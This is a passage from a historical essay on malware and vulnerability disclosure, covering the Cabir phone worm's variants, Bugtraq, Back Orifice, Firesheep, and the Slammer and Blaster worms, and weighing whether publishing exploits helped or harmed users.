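Vallez apparently sent slightly different versions to different companies, and these became Cabir.A and Cabir.B. As of June, F-Secure had found neither in the wild. By August it had unconfirmed reports of Cabir from the Philippines, and in October it reported a sighting in Singapore. Accounts differ on how the worm got out. Kaspersky believes that virus writers had received the file as well as antivirus companies, while Hypponen writes that the author posted it on a website and that other people released it in Southeast Asia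 within two months.

The dates below are when F-Secure found each version, according to its *News from the Lab* (2004, 2005).

| Date | Version | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| June 15 and 16, 2004 | Cabir.A and B | Vallez's own versions, with different text on the screen |
| November 18 | Repackaged Cabir.B | The same worm in a new installation file, on a Chinese web portal |
| December 9 | Cabir.C, D and E | C and D are copies of B with the name and text edited; E is probably another |
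| December 21 | Cabir.F and G | Carried inside other malicious programs |
| December 26 | Cabir.H and I | Compiled from source code, with faster spreading |
| December 28 | Cabir.J | Compiled from the same source code as H |
| January 10, 2005 | Lasco.A | A related worm that also infects installation files |

Most of the people who worked from the binary made clumsy mistakes. One renamed a file inside the worm, which then sent out empty files. Another put Cabir.B into Skulls.B, a trojan (a harmful program that poses as a useful one), but installed the worm in the wrong folder, so it didn't start by itself.

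Cabir.H and Cabir.I, which their writer posted on a web page, were more serious because they could infect any number of phones without a restart. F-Secure had publicly explained the original's limit in August, so anyone who wanted a faster worm could have learned from that explanation what to change.

F-Secure assumed this writer had the original source code. Kaspersky's *Cabir source code published* reported that the code was online and suggested that someone had obtained it before 29A could print it in its zine. The British company Sophos disagreed. According to Network Computing's *Phone Worm Source Code Out, Expect More Threats* (2004), Sophos had found the code on the website of a Brazilian who claimed to have written the worms from scratch. The Brazilian was evidently Marcos Velasco, who sent several Cabir variants to antivirus companies that week and soon afterwards wrote Lasco.

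On January 4, 2005, F-Secure learned that 29A had also published the original source. Two sets of code were then circulating, and people disputed whether Velasco's was derived from Vallez's. In 2006 Kaspersky printed side by side the code each worm uses to send itself over Bluetooth, but did not settle the question. The two pieces of code are very similar, and so are the number and names of the worms' files. But both men could have used Nokia's development kit, which would make some of their code alike, and a programmer who rebuilt Cabir by studying the binary could have copied the file names.

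If Velasco had a leaked copy of 29A's source code, the leak led to a faster-spreading worm. If he was telling the truth, a competent programmer could have made Cabir.H from the binary alone, and keeping the source code secret would not have prevented it.

### Six months and two days

The first edited variants, Cabir.C and Cabir.D, appeared almost six months after Cabir was discovered, and between three and four months after the August reports of infections, when outsiders certainly had the binary. By contrast, Cabir.J appeared two days after Cabir.H and Cabir.I, and Lasco.A appeared six days after 29A's release.

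These intervals overstate the effect of having source code, because they mostly reflect how fast one man worked. Velasco wrote Lasco and probably H, I and J too, and he had working code before 29A published anything. The kinds of changes people made are better evidence of the source code's effect. People with only the binary changed names and packaging, and often broke the worm in the process, while the person with source code fixed its main weakness.

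Kaspersky had predicted "a lot of new versions" of Cabir once the code was public. F-Secure had already assigned letters to ten versions by the end of December 2004. Kaspersky counted 15 in August 2006 and 18 in 2014, so even allowing for differences in how the two companies count, the many new versions it predicted never appeared. Velasco also published the source code of Lasco, and by August 2006 Kaspersky still knew of only one version.

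Public source code had a much larger effect on malicious programs for PCs. F-Secure reported that a speaker at a conference in November 2004 compared malware families whose source code was secret with those whose code was public. Bagle and Mydoom, the secret-source families with the most new variants, had a handful each month. Some public-source families of bots, which let an attacker control hijacked computers, had over 600 in one month. Spammers could use a new bot immediately, while a new version of Cabir earned its maker no money.

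People also did not always need source code to make many variants. Skuller, Kaspersky's name for the Skulls family, had 31 variants by September 2006, twice as many as Cabir, because anyone with a tool for packing installation files could make one.

### Where the worm went

F-Secure knew of Cabir in eight countries when the H and I variants appeared. F-Secure (2005) listed 12 countries in mid-February and 18 by mid-April. A joint list with Kaspersky reached 24 in September 2005. *Cabir's first birthday!* (Willems, 2005) gives a higher figure, over 30 by June, but doesn't name the countries. One infected phone was enough to put a country on the list, so these figures don't measure how many people caught the worm.

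Cabir reached eight countries in the roughly four months before Velasco's code appeared and ten more in the next three and a half months. By this rough comparison, its spread accelerated slightly at most, and part of the increase may be because people were by then more likely to recognize the worm and report it.

The faster versions did escape. *Cabir Hits U.S* (Gray, 2005) reports that Cabir.H and Cabir.I were found in Santa Monica, California, in February. But in several other cases where researchers identified the variant, it was one of the original versions. A woman who worked in Kaspersky's building caught Cabir.A on the Moscow metro. In *One more thing about Egypt* (2005), Hypponen describes a police officer at a security conference in Cairo who asked about odd behaviour on his phone, which turned out to have Cabir.B. In August 2005, someone's phone tried to send Cabir.B to Hypponen's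 in a British hotel lobby.

That same month the worm spread among spectators at the world athletics championships in Helsinki, and F-Secure sent staff to the stadium to clean phones. Hypponen later blamed "a particularly nasty form of Cabir", which may mean one of the faster versions, but the original would also have spread well in a crowd where people constantly walked past each other.

### What later phone malware took from Cabir

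The clearest harm from reused code came in November 2005 with Pbstealer, a trojan that copied the victim's address book and sent it over Bluetooth to the first device it found. Kaspersky traced the sending function to Cabir. Criminals had placed the trojan on a hacked Korean website about an online game. In March 2006 came StealWar, which combined Pbstealer with Cabir and another worm. Reusing one function in a different program is far easier with source code, so Pbstealer and StealWar are the best candidates for damage that publishing Cabir's source code made possible.

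Mabir, a worm that appeared in April 2005, spread by Bluetooth, like Cabir, and also by MMS. Mobile Pipeline's *New Smartphone Worm Spreads Via MMS, Bluetooth* (2005) reports that F-Secure believed Cabir's own author had written it. If F-Secure was right, Mabir can't be counted as a harm of publishing Cabir's source code, because its author already had the code.

Many other trojans included a copy of Cabir. Kaspersky found it inside more than half of the variants of Skuller and several similar families. Skulls.B had done this in November 2004, before any source code was public, so bundling the worm required only the binary.

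Comwar, the phone worm that did most to overtake Cabir, was written by someone else, a Russian programmer, and Kaspersky treats it as a separate line. F-Secure called it Commwarrior. It sent itself by MMS as well as Bluetooth, and the victim paid for the MMS messages. It had reached 22 countries by September 2005, about eight months after the first complaints about it, and in one week of June 2006 a single Russian phone company carried more than 5,000 infected messages. Its author kept the source code secret, which did little to limit the worm's own spread, but Kaspersky gives that secrecy as the reason it had only seven variants and few descendants.

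### Defences, and the growth of smartphones

Antivirus companies adapted quickly. F-Secure first studied Cabir in the bomb shelter under its offices, with a guard at the door to keep colleagues' phones from being infected, and later built two laboratories lined with aluminium and copper. In October 2004 F-Secure released a free removal tool. It also wrote detection rules broad enough to recognize variants it hadn't seen. By September 2005, according to F-Secure, such rules had caught 61 malicious Symbian programs, 74% of those known, without an update.

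Phone makers and network operators moved more slowly. A week after 29A released Cabir's source code, the industry group behind Bluetooth published advice on using it safely. Around the same time, SC Magazine's *Mobile Skullduggery Afoot* reported that manufacturers were starting to include antivirus software. Some Russian operators began scanning MMS traffic. By 2006 Symbian was planning to reserve protected memory for trusted programs, and Nokia later introduced digital signatures, which let a phone check where a program came from.

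It is hard to credit Cabir with much of this. Symbian's plan might stop trojans like Skuller from overwriting system files, but Kaspersky expected worms that spread by Bluetooth and MMS to survive it. Cabir had shown that a worm could spread by asking people repeatedly until they said yes. In November 2006, two and a half years later, the makers had still not changed this, and the method worked on the newest versions of most smartphones.

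The growth of smartphones explains more. Manufacturers sold over 40 million in 2005, and about 70% of smartphones ran Symbian, which gave virus writers a large common target and phone makers a reason to protect it. Kaspersky's Alexander Gostev had predicted phone malware six months before Cabir appeared. Comwar was circulating by January 2005, so without Cabir the first phone worm would probably have appeared about seven months later, and it would have cost people money. The best argument for what Vallez did is that it gave the industry those months to prepare. The argument is weaker if Comwar's author got the idea from him, and nobody has established whether that happened.

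### Result, sample and source

29A could have warned phone makers just by announcing that a worm can pass between phones. But antivirus companies needed a sample to write detection rules, and F-Secure had to run the worm on real phones to learn how badly it spread. 29A could have sent the sample only to those companies. Once virus writers had it too, the worm infected phones in at least eight countries and trojan makers began to include it in their own programs, all before any source code was public.

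Cabir's source code, which 29A published in January 2005, gave defenders very little. F-Secure said on December 27, 2004, that it had never seen the source, yet its existing rules recognized Cabir.J the next day. Attackers could use the code to improve the worm or borrow parts of it, though few did. F-Secure's public weblog had been reporting infections and altered copies for months before the release, so 29A could see what strangers had already done with the binary.

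## Demonstrations meant to force repairs: Bugtraq, Back Orifice and Firesheep

Members of 29A published Cabir mainly for the credit of being first. Other hackers published attacks to get software makers to repair their products. During the 1990s many of these hackers came to see publishing them as a duty to users, and some also built careers on it.

### Bugtraq

In the late 1980s, people who found a flaw usually reported it privately to the maker or to CERT/CC, which passed reports to makers and published nothing until a fix was ready. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, argues that this gave makers no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unrepaired for years, and some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public. People who sympathized with CERT/CC saw the problem too. In April 1994 the computer scientist Gene Spafford wrote that its staff chased makers "sometimes with great pain", and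 that most outside complaints about CERT/CC concerned this part of its work.

Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a public mailing list about security flaws, on November 5, 1993. His welcome message said it was for recognizing and preventing security holes, not for breaking into systems. At first nobody checked messages before they went out, so readers got the full details that CERT/CC tended to remove from its advisories. The first message in the archive was about one of those advisories, and a mathematician in Florida thanked its author for leaving out the "legal noise". Contributors included people at NASA and universities as well as hackers who broke into computers. Chasin began screening messages in June 1995 because of too much chatter. Moderation later kept out credit card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code.

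Supporters of full disclosure said it let administrators check their own systems for holes that attackers already knew about. An article in the magazine of USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, argued that when one person finds a flaw, somebody else has probably found it or soon will. This is why publishing a flaw could feel like an obligation.

The duty was to users, and it didn't rule out talking to the maker first. Some Bugtraq members said they might not bother to contact a company that didn't deserve their help. Levy (2000), by then the list's moderator, told them they had missed the point, because the purpose of working with a maker is to protect its customers.

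### From hobbyists to professionals

*Wearing Many Hats* (Goerzen and Coleman, 2022) uses dozens of interviews and old records to trace how hackers of the 1990s became security professionals. It attributes the change to hackers publishing vulnerabilities openly, which showed their skill, and working on their public image, partly by sorting themselves into "white hats", "grey hats" and "black hats" according to how far they would go outside the law.

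Microsoft was their favourite target. Goerzen and Coleman's article *From subversives to CEOs*, adapted from the same history, describes how the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool in March 1997 that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, the version Microsoft sold to businesses as more secure than its competitors. The tool required administrator rights, and Microsoft replied that it revealed no flaw. That summer, after a hacker described a series of problems in Microsoft's products at the Black Hat security conference, Microsoft employees met him and two other critics for dinner in Las Vegas. A Microsoft manager told the press that "the hackers do a service". One of the three critics, Peiter Zatko of the Boston group L0pht, thought the employees had been forced to come, and he almost walked out.

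L0pht's slogan was "make the theoretical practical". Goerzen and Coleman explain in *Hacking Security* that makers often dismissed reported flaws in their products as "theoretical", and that hackers responded with tools that people without technical skill could use.

Those who published flaws also benefited. Some dropped their pseudonyms so that employers could credit them with their discoveries, and in 2000 L0pht merged into a new security company, @stake. Schneier complained that publishing a flaw was often "a publicity play" by someone with a product to sell, but added that a selfish motive does not make the information bad.

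### Back Orifice

The Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group, announced Back Orifice in July 1998 and released it on August 3, after showing it at the Defcon hacker conference in Las Vegas. The name mocked Microsoft's BackOffice products. Anyone who got the program onto a computer running Windows 95 or 98 could control that computer over a network, copy its files and record what its owner typed. The group's press release, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network*, presents the program as a tool for technical support and for monitoring employees. It also advertises two features that a support technician doesn't need. The program stayed off the list of running programs, and people could attach it to other software, which would then install it unnoticed. In the New York Times, Richtel (1998) gave another purpose, which was to get Microsoft "to pay closer attention to computer security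 issues".

Microsoft (1998) replied on August 4 that Back Orifice exposed no security flaw in Windows. An attack worked only if the victim installed the program, or was tricked into installing it, and the attacker knew the computer's internet address and could connect to it directly. Microsoft concluded that customers who avoided software from unknown sources were not at risk.

In a point-by-point answer, the Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) agreed that Back Orifice didn't exploit a bug. It used functions that Microsoft had documented, and the group considered this the real problem. Windows 95 and 98 let any program read stored passwords, watch the keyboard and hide from the user. The group also pointed out that Back Orifice could search whole ranges of addresses for infected computers, so an attacker didn't need to know a computer's address.

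Back Orifice was therefore a demonstration without an exploit, and Microsoft had no single mistake to correct. Microsoft could have redesigned Windows, which would have taken years, but instead it told worried customers to buy Windows NT. Meanwhile, users depended on antivirus programs for protection, as they did with viruses.

Microsoft's security manager, Scott Culp, emailed Cult of the Dead Cow on the day of the company's reply to ask which vulnerabilities the program used. The group says it called him back and told him the biggest was Windows 95/98 itself. Two days later it published its *Morality Alert*, in which it asked whether the release was immoral and left the answer to "history and human conscience". The statement discusses Microsoft's dealings with the Chinese government at some length but contains almost nothing about the people whose computers strangers might take over.

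Strangers did use Back Orifice to take over computers. The group that released it counted 35,000 downloads in the first four or five days. *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998), issued on September 10 by the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS), reports a rise in hijacked machines since the release. Many of them were running an add-on that posted their presence in a chat channel named after the program. ISS had received more than fifty emails from people asking for help with Back Orifice or a similar program, NetBus. Someone was also distributing a copy of Back Orifice disguised as a removal tool. ISS sold software that detected such programs, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but its report gives specific details.

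Misuse of Back Orifice continued for years. Knudsen (2002), in *Tracking the Back Orifice Trojan On a University Network*, describes how several students' computers at a large American university were found in February 2001 to be infected with Back Orifice and an add-on that was supposed to email the attacker. The computers sent thousands of messages to a mail company in Australia and helped overwhelm its servers. Three people needed eight days to find and clean the machines. Knudsen thought the group could have raised awareness in a less harmful way.

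Back Orifice's share of this harm is harder to estimate because NetBus was already available. NetBus did most of what Back Orifice did and more, and it also ran on Windows NT, but according to ISS, people had only recently begun to use it widely for attacks. Intruders thus had a suitable tool before August 1998, and the publicity around Back Orifice probably taught many of them that such tools existed and worked. If so, a demonstration without the download would have prevented only some of the break-ins.

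The Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice 2000 in July 1999, this time with source code and support for Windows NT. The group claimed 300,000 downloads of the first version and hoped the new one would push Microsoft "to finally implement a security model". Microsoft had prepared better than the year before and had antivirus companies ready to update their products as soon as the program appeared (Microsoft, 1999). But its position had not changed. The manager Jason Garms answered "Absolutely not" when an interviewer for the company's own press service asked whether a flaw in Windows let outsiders control computers.

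### "Information anarchy"

In 2001 several worms, including Code Red and Nimda, spread through computers around the world. That October Culp, who now ran Microsoft's security response centre, blamed people who published exploits. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) wrote that all five worms he listed used vulnerabilities for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. Some contained the same code and file names as the published exploit.

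Culp also disputed the supposed benefits of publishing exploits. He argued that administrators need to know how to install a fix, not how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He also argued that published exploits did not frighten users into protecting themselves. Fixes for the flaws had been available for as long as a year before the worms arrived, but few people had installed them.

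Levy (2001) had already answered the charge about Code Red in *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil*. Critics said the worm resulted from a detailed description of the flaw published by eEye, the security company that had found it. Levy replied that the worm attacked the flaw in a different and more sophisticated way than eEye had described. It was also based on an earlier worm, which exploited another Microsoft flaw whose details nobody had published. Levy concluded that news of the flaw had prompted the worm but that eEye's details had not helped its author, so Microsoft's own warning was just as likely to have set it off. This weakens one of Culp's five examples, but it doesn't explain the worms with copied code.

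Culp had compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Levy (2001) replied in October that Culp had "missed the fact that the movie house is on fire". Alan Cox, a leading Linux developer, told The Register (2001) that "just waiting for vendors sadly doesn't work" and that he supported full disclosure when a vendor didn't respond or when attackers already knew of the flaw.

Schneier tried to compare secrecy and publication on one graph. He asked readers to plot the danger from a flaw over time and treat the area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure, as the total harm. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw and as the news spreads, then jumps when someone releases an easy tool. It falls after a fix but never reaches zero, because some people don't install it. Secrecy may keep the danger low for a long time, while publication increases it but may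 shorten it. If a secret flaw leads to one break-in a month for two years, the total is 24. If publication leads to ten a month but forces a fix within two months, the total is 20, plus any later break-ins on computers without the fix. Culp had pointed out that this last number could be very large.

Schneier believed that publishing a flaw usually reduced users' total exposure to attack, and that makers would deny the flaw until they saw working code. Yet he agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible. It is hard to follow both pieces of advice, because code that convinces a reluctant maker may need only a little more work before an unskilled attacker can use it.

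### Unskilled attackers and Antisec

The security expert Marcus Ranum had made a similar complaint in July 2000. According to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws*, he told the Black Hat conference that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning people who attack computers with tools they could not have written.

That December the security engineer Brian Martin tested this claim in USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000). He used records from Attrition, a website that kept copies of defaced web pages. For eight exploits, he compared average daily defacements in the two weeks before release with those in the four weeks after. Defacements generally rose, although some of the largest increases came months later, when people had improved exploits that were hard to use at first. After two Linux exploits came out in the summer of 2000, groups that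 had mostly attacked Windows switched to Linux.

Martin chose the eight cases because they were clear, and defacements were rising over the period anyway, so his figures probably overstate the average effect. The switch to Linux is more convincing evidence, because a general rise in vandalism wouldn't explain it. But Martin did not conclude that publication was wrong. He wrote that secret exploits sometimes circulated among hackers for up to a year, and that the people who had them avoided defacing anything so they wouldn't be noticed. His data therefore include the extra attacks by unskilled people but not the quiet ones that publication may have ended. The magazine's editor added that someone had broken into his home computers within two hours of an exploit's publication, before the fix arrived, even though the fix took only four hours.

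Hackers in the Anti-Security Movement, or Antisec, whose radical wing attacked *Phrack*'s servers, shared Ranum's contempt for script kiddies. Many thought that only underground hackers should know about exploits. When secrecy failed to slow the security industry's growth, some broke into white hats' computers and urged others to do the same. These break-ins became so common that security professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage. Around 2010, an offshoot of the activist group Anonymous took the name AntiSec and leaked documents to expose how governments and companies used security technology for surveillance.

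Antisec's secrecy would have denied exploits to script kiddies, but it would also have kept administrators and vendors from learning about flaws that the movement's own members could use. Levy argued that secrecy on that scale rarely lasts, and listed several exploits that had leaked from small private groups.

### Deadlines

Both sides gradually accepted coordinated disclosure with a deadline. In 2000 a hacker called rain forest puppy posted a set of rules to Bugtraq. The second version gave a product's maker five working days to reply to the person who reported a flaw, according to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*.

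CERT/CC (2000) announced on October 9 that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix existed. It could publish sooner if attacks had begun, or later if a repair required changing a technical standard. CERT/CC explained that people who found flaws often felt they had no choice but to publish them to coerce the makers into fixing them. The deadline kept pressure on the makers, but CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, far more people were harmed by their malicious use than could benefit from them.

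A month after Culp's essay, Microsoft and five security companies announced stricter disclosure rules for themselves. Poulsen (2001), in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan*, reports that members would leave exploit code and details of possible attacks out of their first public warning and could publish more 30 days later. The 30 days began with the public warning, while CERT/CC's waiting period began with the private report. The plan therefore gave users time to install a fix but did not limit how long a maker could take to produce one. Chris Wysopal of @stake, formerly of L0pht, was the plan's main designer and said he wanted equally strict standards for makers. Members could still share details with customers who signed a secrecy agreement, and Levy called the group an "information cartel".

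Some people rejected any compromise. In July 2002 a group that thought Bugtraq had changed for the worse announced an unmoderated alternative in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002). Three years later, an industry analyst doubted that exploits helped organizations, so a security company that published them asked members of both lists how exploits had helped theirs. Evanchik (2005) answered that exploits had taught him to test his own network, and that makers would take their time over repairs if there were no exploit. ChayoteMu (2005), a student, wrote that he had never really understood how an attack worked until he could read the code. Other researchers had become more cautious, including David Litchfield, who changed his mind about publishing exploits after someone used his code in a worm.

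JKU, which argued for publishing exploits, considers the basic dispute about disclosure settled. It says most people now accept publication after a reasonable delay, and 90 days has become "a workable compromise" for most software flaws. People still argue about whether to include the exploit. The researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched Bugtraq at Defcon in August 2026. The list is looking for volunteer moderators (Bugtraq, 2026).

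### Firesheep

Eric Butler, a programmer in Seattle, released Firesheep, an add-on for the Firefox browser, at a San Diego hacker conference on October 24, 2010. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies them from then on. Many sites encrypted the password but sent the cookie unprotected, so anyone on the same open wireless network could copy it and use the account. Firesheep showed the names and photos of people whose cookies it had picked up, and double-clicking on a person opened their account.

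Butler wrote in *Firesheep* (codebutler, 2010) that people had talked this problem "to death" while popular sites kept ignoring it. The remedy was HTTPS, which had existed since 1994 and encrypts all traffic between a browser and a website. Butler's announcement mentions no private warning or deadline for the websites, but they would have learned nothing new from one.

HITB's *Firesheep's a Huge Hit with Amateur Hackers* reports over 104,000 downloads in the first 24 hours. The slides for *Firesheep* (Butler and Gallagher, 2010) give a total of 919,997 by December 9. Download counts don't measure how many people broke into a stranger's account, since curious users and security staff also wanted to try the program. In *Releasing Firesheep*, Fratto (2010) reports that he took three minutes to download it and get into his wife's Facebook account. He thought Butler had the right intention but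 had chosen the wrong way to act on it.

Butler and Gallagher were pleased that hundreds of thousands of people had thought about security "for a moment", but frustrated by the press coverage. CNN and Forbes warned readers about open wireless networks, although the fault lay with the websites. Antivirus programs began to block Firesheep, but this protected nobody because Firesheep ran on the attacker's own computer.

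### Did the pressure produce the repairs?

Facebook began offering HTTPS for the whole site on January 26, 2011, three months after Firesheep, but users had to turn it on themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook HTTPS Now Works, but Forgot SSL Authentication* (2011) notes that the weakness had been widely known for three years and that the protection was still incomplete. Twitter added a similar option in March 2011. Facebook started making HTTPS the default in November 2012, first in North America, according to Dark Reading's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default*.

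The timing suggests that Firesheep mattered, but events in Tunisia may have too. During the uprising that January, the country's internet providers ran code that stole people's Facebook passwords. Facebook had reportedly already used HTTPS against this attack before offering it to everyone (Prince, *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*, 2011). Silicon UK's *Why Egypt Needs Facebook’s Privacy Protection* also attributes the change partly to Tunisia. Three months is a short time to encrypt such a large site, so Facebook may have started the work before either event. Google had made HTTPS the default for Gmail by January 2010 (Palo Alto Networks, *Facebook Goes HTTPS*, 2011), so at least one large company acted without Firesheep. Butler's program most likely brought forward a change that was already coming, by months rather than years.

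The case for Back Orifice is weaker. Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority in 2002, and the company then hired hackers and invited others to speak at its own conference. Goerzen and Coleman credit the long campaign of criticism, of which Back Orifice was the most famous part. But they rely heavily on the memories of hackers who took part, and acknowledge that the early efforts had little effect. Gates's announcement came more than three years after Back Orifice. In the year before the announcement, the worms had caused damage that Culp put in the billions of dollars, and the research firm Gartner had advised customers to abandon Microsoft's web server.

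If the worms led Microsoft to change its priorities, full disclosure may still have contributed, though not in the way its supporters intended. They argued that the threat of attacks would make a company repair its products before its customers were attacked. On Culp's account, published exploits helped people write worms, and Microsoft changed its priorities only after those worms struck.

Schneier wrote that makers had become much faster at fixing flaws since full disclosure became normal, but he gave no figures. Culp's evidence doesn't refute him, because it concerns users. The makers had fixed the flaws before the worms appeared, but their customers hadn't installed the fixes. Firesheep had an advantage over most exploits here, because once a website encrypted its pages by default, Firesheep stopped working on that site and all the site's users were protected without installing anything.

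## Slammer, Blaster and BlueKeep: published, rebuilt and withheld exploits

Unlike Facebook, most software makers can only release a fix and wait for each owner to install it. Until they do, an attacker with a suitable exploit can write a worm that takes over one machine after another without anyone clicking on anything. Four flaws gave attackers this chance between 2002 and 2019. The maker released a fix for each flaw before the first large attack, but researchers published far more about some of the flaws than about others.

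| Case | Fix | What researchers published at first | First public exploit | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | July 2002 | A working exploit | August 2002 | Worm, January 25, 2003 |
| Blaster | July 16, 2003 | A warning without details | July 25, 2003, from another group | Worm, August 11, 2003 |
| Witty | March 9, 2004 | A general description, on March 18 | None known | Worm, March 19, 2004 |
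| BlueKeep | May 14, 2019 | Warnings, while working exploits stayed private | September 6, 2019 | Break-ins by hand, confirmed November 2, 2019 |

### Slammer

In May 2002 a bank in Frankfurt hired the British company Next Generation Security Software (NGSSoftware) to attack its database servers. NGSSoftware co-founder David Litchfield found several flaws in Microsoft's SQL Server, including one that let him take over a server by sending it a single message. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalls that he sent Microsoft his exploit and asked whether he could talk about the flaws at that summer's Black Hat conference. Microsoft agreed and promised to have a fix ready by then.

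Microsoft released the fix in July. In August Litchfield demonstrated the exploit at Black Hat, published the code, and warned that the flaw could lead to the next big worm. According to *Slammer* (Leyden, 2003), NGSSoftware explained the code in a paper the following month.

Slammer started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, 2003. It sent copies of itself to random internet addresses, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) tracked it in *Inside the Slammer Worm* by recording the copies that reached unused blocks of addresses. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A companion report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

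After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million copies of the worm a second, and its growth slowed because many networks could carry no more traffic. The researchers saw 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from trying the addresses the researchers were watching.

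Slammer spread quickly mainly because of the flaw it exploited. The whole worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into one message that needed no reply, whereas Code Red had to wait for each target to reply before it could send anything harmful. Slammer didn't destroy data, but its traffic blocked networks and crashed equipment. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines failed, and emergency operators in Bellevue, Washington, lost the terminals they used to enter calls. Many network operators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour, but it had reached almost every machine it could infect long before then.

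### Litchfield's doubts

On January 29 Litchfield told the readers of Bugtraq that the worm's author had used his exploit as a template. Both programs used the same memory addresses inside SQL Server and had the same jump and the same eight do-nothing instructions, or NOPs, in the same place. Some people suspected a Chinese hacker called lion, whose exploit also matched because it was an exact copy of Litchfield's. Others took the NOPs, which Litchfield had put there himself, for the signature of a hacker named nop.

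The rest of the worm was new. Litchfield's exploit gave an attacker remote control of one server but could not spread. He estimated that it had saved the worm's author "around 20 or so minutes", because the author evidently knew how to write such exploits. Litchfield had a reason to prefer a low figure, since the exploit was his. Moore and colleagues also found that the author had borrowed much of the code from a published exploit, and they rated the author's skill as decent but not remarkable. Litchfield called the flaw trivial to exploit, so someone at that level could probably have done it without help, but might have needed much longer than 20 minutes.

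The failure of the emergency terminals troubled him more than the copying. He wrote that the next big worm might stop enough critical machines to kill people, "and I don't want to feel that I've contributed to that". He was due to speak about a different Microsoft flaw at another Black Hat conference in February. He asked whether he should publish the code for it, or even discuss it in public.

*Slammer Worm Raises Bigger Security Questions* (Fisher, 2003) reports that more than 100 people had replied to David Litchfield by the next day, and that all of them asked him to keep publishing. *Response to David Litchfield on Responsible Disclosure and Infosec Research* (Coombs, 2003) argues that the public gains "little or no security benefit from keeping knowledge obscure". Bugtraq's readers were the people most likely to find an exploit useful, and the airline passengers and bank customers whom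 Slammer had inconvenienced didn't read the list.

Litchfield first told Fisher that he would decide case by case, and would publish code only after a grace period. By February 5 he had decided to keep publishing it. Fisher (2003) called the episode a "brief crisis of conscience" in *NGS Researchers to Continue Sharing Code*. In the explanation Leyden printed, Litchfield argued that attackers could find any flaw from its fix, so the details mostly helped people who made detection tools or managed firewalls. He also thought programmers dismiss warnings about dangerous code until someone shows them the danger. Seven of the people who wrote to him said they had used exploits to get bigger security budgets, which was the most specific evidence of a benefit that he reported.

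He still changed his practice. Before Slammer, NGSSoftware waited only for a fix to exist before it published details. Afterwards, it also gave users 90 days to install the fix. Cooper approved of the delay (*Three Cheers for Disclosure*, 2005). Cooper ran a mailing list on Microsoft security and had not seen one subscriber thank the company for the details when they came out. Many subscribers dismissed them as advertising. Cooper suspected that most security staff relied on a few specialists to turn such details into detection rules or tests. If so, NGSSoftware could have helped most security staff by telling only the specialists.

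By August 2005 Litchfield was considering whether to publish details at all. "What was valid two or three years ago isn't valid anymore", he said in eWeek's *Security Firm May Stay Mum* (2005). He thought organized criminals had become a bigger threat, and he no longer believed that publishing details would educate programmers. He thought those who had still not learned about buffer overflows never would.

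### Blaster

Six months after Slammer, a Polish research group called Last Stage of Delirium found a worse flaw and published much less about it. The flaw was in a part of Windows that lets one computer request a task from another, such as printing a file. It affected Windows NT 4.0, 2000, XP and Server 2003 as shipped, so home computers were exposed as well as servers. Microsoft (2003) released a fix on July 16 and revealed little about the flaw. The same day, Last Stage of Delirium (2003) called it "an enormous threat" in *Critical security vulnerability in Microsoft Operating Systems* and announced that it would not publish code or technical details "at the moment".

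Robert Graham, then chief scientist of the security company ISS, had spent three years preparing a product for a flaw like this. His *10 years of Blaster* (Errata Security, 2013) describes how his colleagues compared the fixed program with the old one. Within an hour, one of them noticed that the space reserved for a piece of text had grown from 32 bytes to 512. Graham had meanwhile studied which messages this part of Windows accepts and identified the same field, which holds a computer's name. About three hours later, his colleague had a rough working exploit. Graham writes that the people who had hidden the details "only delayed us by 1 hour".

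This was patch comparison done by hand, five years before Brumley and colleagues automated a form of it and more than two decades before attackers could give the job to AI. Litchfield had claimed that February that thousands of people could do it within minutes. Graham's experience supports the claim that experts could do it quickly, though not quite within minutes. He expected someone to publish an exploit within a week and a worm to follow the next day, so he raised his company's public alert level. When nothing happened, colleagues teased him about his "imminent" worm for most of a month. He had correctly judged how fast skilled people could build an exploit, but most of those who could do so in an afternoon evidently did not want to publish it or write a worm.

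On July 25, nine days after Microsoft released its fix, the Chinese group X Focus sent an exploit to several public mailing lists. The group had reverse-engineered the fix, according to court papers in a later case about a variant of the worm. Its code worked on only three versions of Windows. HD Moore, founder of the Metasploit Project, a free collection of exploits for testing networks, extended it to at least seven. "I don't like broken exploits, so I fixed it", Moore says in *Hacker code could unleash Windows worm* (Lemos, 2003). He put the improved version on a website he ran from home, where requests for it soon reached 300 to 400 a second and knocked out his connection. He told Lemos that someone would almost certainly turn the flaw into a worm.

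Microsoft objected that publishing the exploit did not make its customers safer. It also put warnings on its home page and on other pages unrelated to security, which *Critical Windows Flaw a Potential Springboard for Damaging Worm* (Bekker, 2003) called unusual. Marc Maiffret of eEye, which critics had blamed for Code Red, also opposed releasing exploits, but he saw the X Focus code as proof that people could write one without a detailed description of the flaw.

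Blaster appeared on August 11, 17 days after the X Focus exploit. Its author had copied code directly from Moore's version and used the same back door to send the worm to each new victim. When Graham analyzed the worm, he found other copied code. One routine contained an error so distinctive that he found the page it came from by searching the web for it.

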